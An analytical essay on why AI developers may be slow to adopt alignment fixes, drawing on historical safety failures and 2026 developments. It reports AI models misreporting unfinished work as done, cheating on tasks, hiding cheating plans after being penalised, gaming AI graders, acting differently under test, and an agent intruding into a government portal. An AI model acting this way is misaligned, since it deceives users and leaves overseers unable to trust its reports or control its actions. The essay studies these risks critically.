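Michael Dickens replied two months later, in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (2026), that "we likely still die". Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle. It had no brakes, which pumps had not needed, and he is said to have crashed it into a wall. Dickens asks readers to imagine that they must design that vehicle in 1765, that they know only about pumps, and that any mistake will kill them.

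His essay describes two routes to disaster. In the first, a developer aligns a system that is not quite powerful enough to kill everyone, then builds a stronger one. The old methods fail on the new system in ways the developer could have fixed with a little tinkering. But the new system is clever enough to pass the tests that caught its predecessor's faults, and it escapes or the developer releases it before anyone notices. In the second, the developer knows how to align the system but skips the work, which takes time, because it fears a competitor or because its chief executive wants power.

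A failure of adoption occurs only when a developer skips the work. If a developer uses the best methods it has and they fail on a stronger system, it had no working fix to neglect. Alignment is easy in the sense relevant here only if known or readily found methods would be enough when used.

One reader objected that a charitable reading of Olah's scale already counts the difficulty of getting a stronger system right. Another thought that in a "steam engine" world, developers don't have to succeed on the first try, because they train many smaller systems of similar design before the largest one. Dickens had argued that people can't predict how a system that out-thinks them will think, but this reader answered that new problems may be possible at every step without being likely.

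Judging by Dickens's own estimate, he and Hubinger disagree less about adoption than it seems. In a footnote, Dickens gives an off-the-cuff 10% chance of extinction if alignment is easy and the methods also work on superintelligent AI. Since this assumes the methods carry over to stronger systems, the 10% must come mostly from developers who don't use them. He reasonably calls this "ludicrously high", but someone who sees a 90% chance of avoiding extinction could also say, as Hubinger does, that he does not expect failure. The "likely" in Dickens's title depends on methods failing to carry over.

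Dickens also wrote that no leading AI company had credibly shown it would do the right thing when the time came. Later, in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI did pause some of their work, but only for weeks and after embarrassing incidents. In Dickens's scenario, a developer would have to stop before anything had visibly gone wrong, when its lead was most valuable.

### Whether self-interest is enough

Some optimists think companies will fix misaligned AI because it hurts them. The owner of a coal plant suffers almost none of the damage from its carbon dioxide, so limiting climate change requires laws. A company that uses misaligned AI is more like one with a dishonest employee or sloppy accounts, and companies already pay for audits to guard against those. Customers also want AI that follows instructions, keeps their data private and doesn't fake test results. This demand is largely why companies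 quickly adopted training on human preferences.

A company's self-interest covers only its own share of the damage, so AI still has the split costs that were common in the slow cases. Suppose a safety measure costs $100 million a year and removes a 1% yearly chance of an accident that would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else $500 billion. The measure saves the developer an average of only $50 million a year, so a developer that looks only at its own losses will skip it, even though it saves the world an average of $5.05 billion a year, about 50 times its cost.

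A company can also suppress the visible signs of a problem without fixing the cause. When OpenAI penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, the model learned to hide those plans and kept cheating, which made the problem harder to notice.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, answers the self-interest argument in more detail in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). He had been using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long, difficult tasks. They often claimed to have finished when they had not, and on some kinds of task he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time. In one case, he had a model use an existing script to set up some new computers. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the model reported that the job was done. When he asked the models directly about problems like these, they usually admitted them.

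This is one expert's experience with models that Anthropic has since improved on, and he acknowledges that he uses AI in unusually demanding ways. He thought there was about a 70% chance that companies would greatly reduce these problems within a year on tasks like his, because the faults are noticeable and bad for business. But he thought similar faults would very likely persist in work that is extremely hard to check, where even human experts often disagree.

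Alignment research is often that kind of work, and AI companies hope to hand much of it to AI. Greenblatt points out that a company could collect good training data for the tasks that make its models more capable, which are often fairly easy to check, without helping safety research much. In 2026, Anthropic's automated researchers worked on the easier part of the problem, because they were trying to improve scores that the company could measure. Greenblatt concludes that commercial incentives "don't solve the problem but might help a bunch".

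Even if every company adopted an alignment fix, AI might not become safer. *Announcing the SPT model web app for AI governance* describes a scenario in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every relevant company and government about it, yet several years later the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before. One possible reason is that companies respond to the better method by building more powerful systems or giving them more freedom, as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. In that case, the adoption lag would be close to zero, but the fix would have made AI more useful and left the risk unchanged.

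### Optimists and their critics in 2026

By 2026 some researchers had become much more hopeful about the technical problem. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026). He expects developers to have many chances to fail and learn, because progress has been smooth and no single new model will give its owner a decisive advantage. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. He made that estimate assuming no further progress in alignment research.

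Others accept that the problem may be solvable but doubt that companies will solve it unprompted. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that people still have to do the work. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. He estimates that their systems would have to be millions of times safer to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors.

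Greenblatt has written that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7%, which is within Dalrymple's range. But Dalrymple's estimate doesn't depend on further alignment progress, while Greenblatt's requires international cooperation between governments and heavy investment in safety. Greenblatt thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". If he is right, a long delay in adopting known fixes could do a great deal of harm even though the technical problem is manageable.

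## Which failure mechanisms carry over to AI

An AI company has a strong reason to fix a fault that annoys its customers. In November 2026, most of the feedback on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was negative, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The model solved extremely hard problems but often misread what people wanted. Sam Altman promised, without a regulator having to ask, that OpenAI's next models would be nicer to work with.

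A fault that appears only when nobody is watching, or only once a model is far more capable, produces no complaints and loses no sales. Mowshowitz thought Astra was very good at producing work that an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not it was what the user intended. A user who can't check such work may be happy with it.

The verdicts in the table are for hidden faults. Complaints would weaken most of these mechanisms where users can see the fault.

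| Mechanism | Does it carry over? | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Split costs | Likely | Liability for harm to outsiders |
| First mover punished | Likely | One rule for every large developer |
| Burden of proof on the warner | Likely | A duty to show safety before release |
| Invisible benefit | Likely | Published counts of what monitors catch |
| Execution gap | Likely | Protections that are on by default |
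| Normalization of deviance | Uncertain | Stopping rules written in advance |
| Neglect of prevention | Uncertain | Permanent agencies with their own budgets |
| Theory conflict | Likely not | Open publication of safety research |

### Costs and competition

Split costs deserve the most weight, because they best separated the slow historical cases from the fast ones. Costs are also split at frontier developers, since much of the harm from a serious accident would fall on outsiders. The Hugging Face break-in is one example. Mills (2026) reports another in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, where an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health insurance statistics in June 2026.

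Oil companies sold leaded gasoline even though their own executives and their families breathed the exhaust. AI companies might likewise fail to prevent an accident that would kill everyone, including their executives.

Developers also have reason to fear adopting safety measures before their competitors do. Anthropic gave this as a reason when it dropped its commitment to pause. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned earlier commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

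The usual remedy is a rule that binds every competitor, and at least one AI developer is asking for one. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal law that would require the largest developers to undergo regular outside evaluation. The law would also override some state laws, so Anthropic may want a single national rule, as the drug makers did in 1982.

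Companies could also slow down together if each could check that the others had done so. OpenAI has proposed comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and has published its own figures even though they help its rivals. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes this but notes that perplexity captures only the first stage of training, and that scores are hard to compare between companies that split text into different units.

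### Proof and visibility

California's main AI safety law, SB 53, lets companies design their own safeguards and publish the evidence for them, while government bodies check the claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach, arguing that acting too early could lock in bad policies and acting too late could leave people exposed, so the law should first produce better evidence. The approach improves on Robert Kehoe's rule for lead because somebody outside the industry is supposed to look for harm. But a company does not have to convince the state that a model is safe before releasing it.

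Anthropic's draft bill would leave the government with a heavy burden of proof. To block a model, officials would have to persuade a federal judge that it could foreseeably cause a disaster in the near future that kills or badly hurts more than 50 people or causes losses above $1 billion. Baker Botts points out that no incident the leading companies have disclosed has done that much harm, so officials would have to argue from a prediction, as Thiokol's engineers did the night before the Challenger launch.

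Developers also control much of the evidence. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The company said the data could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason for secrecy, but the public still has to trust METR for the conclusion.

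The benefit of preventing a hidden fault is almost by definition invisible. Monitors could help by giving staff something to count, as Michigan's hospitals counted weeks without an infection. But a count of zero would be harder to interpret than in a hospital, because a capable model might have learned to avoid detection. Invisible benefits probably matter less than the previous three mechanisms, since several fixes that were adopted quickly also had them.

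Theory conflict is the mechanism least likely to carry over. Semmelweis's colleagues had a rival explanation of childbed fever, but the leading AI developers publish research on misalignment themselves. The White House accord that six companies signed calls for them to monitor their models' alignment and lists models hacking systems in unintended ways as a danger, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*. An optimistic theory that alignment mostly happens without deliberate effort could still spread and give developers a reason to skip a fix.

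### Habits inside the companies

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that the conditions behind the Challenger disaster are all present in AI: production pressure, false assurance from past success, secrecy and weak independent oversight. It compares the present to the years before earlier accidents. These conditions make drift possible but do not show that it is happening.

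The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI staff let a test continue after an alert in June, much as NASA kept flying the shuttle despite O-ring erosion. But after the break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work, while NASA's Lawrence Mulloy waived his own launch constraint for every flight. A long run of small anomalies that no outsider sees would be a harder test. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for clearing severe alerts is useful here because it sets the rule before anyone is under pressure.

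The evidence for an execution gap is stronger. OpenAI had working monitors but did not run them on its hacking exercises, and Anthropic broke its own rule about grading written reasoning. The pattern may be wider. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that companies' practices fell short of their public commitments (Cumming, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, 2025). In the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the best of nine developers got a B− for its safety framework, but no developer got better than a D+ for existential safety, and six got an F. These grades are partly a matter of opinion and can penalise a company that is careful but secretive.

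Some fixes would largely avoid this gap. If developers can train a fault out of a model, every copy of the retrained model has the fix, but a monitor helps only when somebody runs it and acts on its alerts.

It is less clear whether societies will neglect prevention. Australia announced compulsory safety duties in November 2026, after the intrusion into its government portal, and Mills expects legislation in early 2027. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the working time the company's researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, with faster growth after the Hugging Face incident. Both fit the pattern of acting after something goes wrong. But California passed SB 53 in 2025, before any of these incidents. According to Tam's *United States*, several bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits or evaluations before release, but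 none had become law by late November 2026.

### How AI differs from the historical cases

Several differences favour quick adoption. There are few frontier developers, so a regulator could identify every one, which would have been impractical for the builders who used asbestos. Developers could copy many alignment fixes as software or published training methods, whereas some earlier fixes required rebuilding refineries or waiting for old equipment to wear out. Unlike the shuttle astronauts, many of the developers' employees know about the risk, and they work on it full time.

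Other differences make delay more dangerous with AI. Lead and asbestos did their damage over decades, which gave doctors time to collect evidence. AI companies are also racing, and some of their leaders think a few months' delay could decide who controls the industry, which no refiner expected. And unlike an O-ring, a model that can tell when people are testing it might behave better during the test.

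The most serious difference is that an AI failure might leave no chance to learn from it. NASA could redesign the booster joint after losing Challenger, but *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* warns that a large enough AI failure might be impossible to recover from, or so hard to understand that nobody learns the right lesson. Nobody knows how likely this is. If it is at all likely, societies cannot rely on a disaster to shock people into acting, which is how long delays have usually ended.

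### Six developers and one fix

Having few developers is less reassuring if one careless company can cause a catastrophe. Suppose there are six, and each adopts a fix in time with probability 0.95. If their decisions are independent, the probability that all six do so is:

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

So there is about a one in four chance that at least one company does not. For the combined probability to reach 0.95, each company's probability would have to be about 0.991. With nine companies at 0.95 each, the combined probability falls to 0.63.

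The decisions probably aren't independent, because the companies read the same research, hire from one another and face some of the same laws. Suppose that with probability c a common cause decides the matter for all six at once, and otherwise they decide separately. Then:

P(all six adopt) = 0.95c + 0.95⁶(1 − c)

If c is 0.5, the probability is 0.84, and if c is 1, it is 0.95. But the average number of companies without the fix is 0.3 in every case. Correlation changes how the failures cluster. With independent decisions, the chance that all six fail together is 1 in 64 million, and with a single common cause it is 1 in 20. Correlation therefore helps if one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, but hurts if careful developers could have contained the damage.

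A law that raised each company's probability to 0.99 would raise the combined figure to 0.94, but it would have to cover all six. If five companies were at 0.99 and a sixth, outside the law, were at 0.7, the combined figure would be 0.67, lower than if there were no law and all six were at 0.95. This is a practical concern because the three developers with failing overall grades in July 2026 were xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France.

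A shared supplier also reduces the number of separate decisions. If four of the six companies used the same supplier's monitoring system, and the supplier included the fix with probability 0.95, only three decisions would have to go right, and the probability that all three did would be 0.86. But a fault in that system would affect all four companies at once.

Nobody has measured the 0.95, and it may be generous. At 0.8, the chance that all six adopt the fix is only 0.26.

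### Comparing the lag with the pace of AI

A one-year lag would have been excellent for leaded gasoline, but it may be long for AI. If some measure of capability doubles every D months and the lag is L months, the measure grows during the lag by a factor of:

2^(L/D)

With a doubling time of four months, a one-year lag spans three doublings, or an eightfold increase. OpenAI and Anthropic took about 17 months to start monitoring agents during security tests, which is just over four doublings, or a factor of 19. A fix that researchers tested at the start of such a lag would have to work on a very different model by the end.

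The four-month figure comes from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. METR updated its estimates in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the latest doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. During a one-year lag, the time horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 if it doubles every seven months, and by a factor of 10 if it doubles every 3.6 months.

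The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's earlier analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

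The measurement is weakest for the longest tasks. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the human times for the rest (METR, 2026). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. The November update added longer tasks, but most of its human times are also estimates.

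METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, because a computer can usually check the answer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam uses data from inside AI companies to calculate that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, and he finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections implied. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch AI, a research group, gave six leading models some of its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees.

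OpenAI's own numbers are less discouraging at lower success rates. In March, its agents completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October, they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. So in seven months, the length of the tasks they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled.

The comparison therefore depends on which ability makes a model dangerous. An attacker who can try many times may need only occasional success, while an AI secretly running a long project would need to be reliable. A model with an eightfold longer task horizon is not necessarily eight times as dangerous, and some fixes may work just as well on the stronger model. The calculation shows only how much a measure would increase during the lag if it kept growing steadily.

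Growth may not stay steady. METR estimated Anthropic's speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times and very tentatively attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research. If the speed-up continues, a lag of the same length will cover more progress each year, unless companies use AI to speed up safety work just as much.

### What would shorten the lag

Liability directly addresses split costs by making the developer pay for harm to outsiders. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that the governor signed in September 2026. Under these laws, a developer can reduce its legal liability by voluntarily hiring an auditor. That gives a company a reason to act before anyone is hurt, which asbestos lawsuits mostly did not. Liability works poorly for the largest disasters because a court cannot collect more than a company has.

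Fixed fines are weaker still unless they are large. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so even the higher fine is less than 0.6% of a year's revenue.

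Compulsory audits would help with the burden of proof and the execution gap if auditors can see what staff really do. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, which is about 13 months from late November 2026, or just over three doublings at the four-month rate. The White House accord already calls for outside auditors but sets no detailed standards for what they must test. In September, California's governor ordered faster work on the state's audit system and raised the possibility of placing approved auditors inside frontier companies.

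Changing default settings is probably the easiest improvement. A company could build its testing software so that an exercise will not start unless the network is sealed and a monitor is running. Staff could still override this for a good reason, but someone would have to sign for the decision. Putting folic acid in flour worked similarly, because nobody had to remember to take a tablet.

Developers would move fastest on a fix that also improves the product, as they did with training on human preferences. A method that stopped agents from claiming to have finished work they hadn't done would please customers and help researchers who want to hand alignment work to AI. But training a model until people stop complaining could simply teach it to hide its mistakes, so developers would need tests never used in training to check whether the fix had worked.
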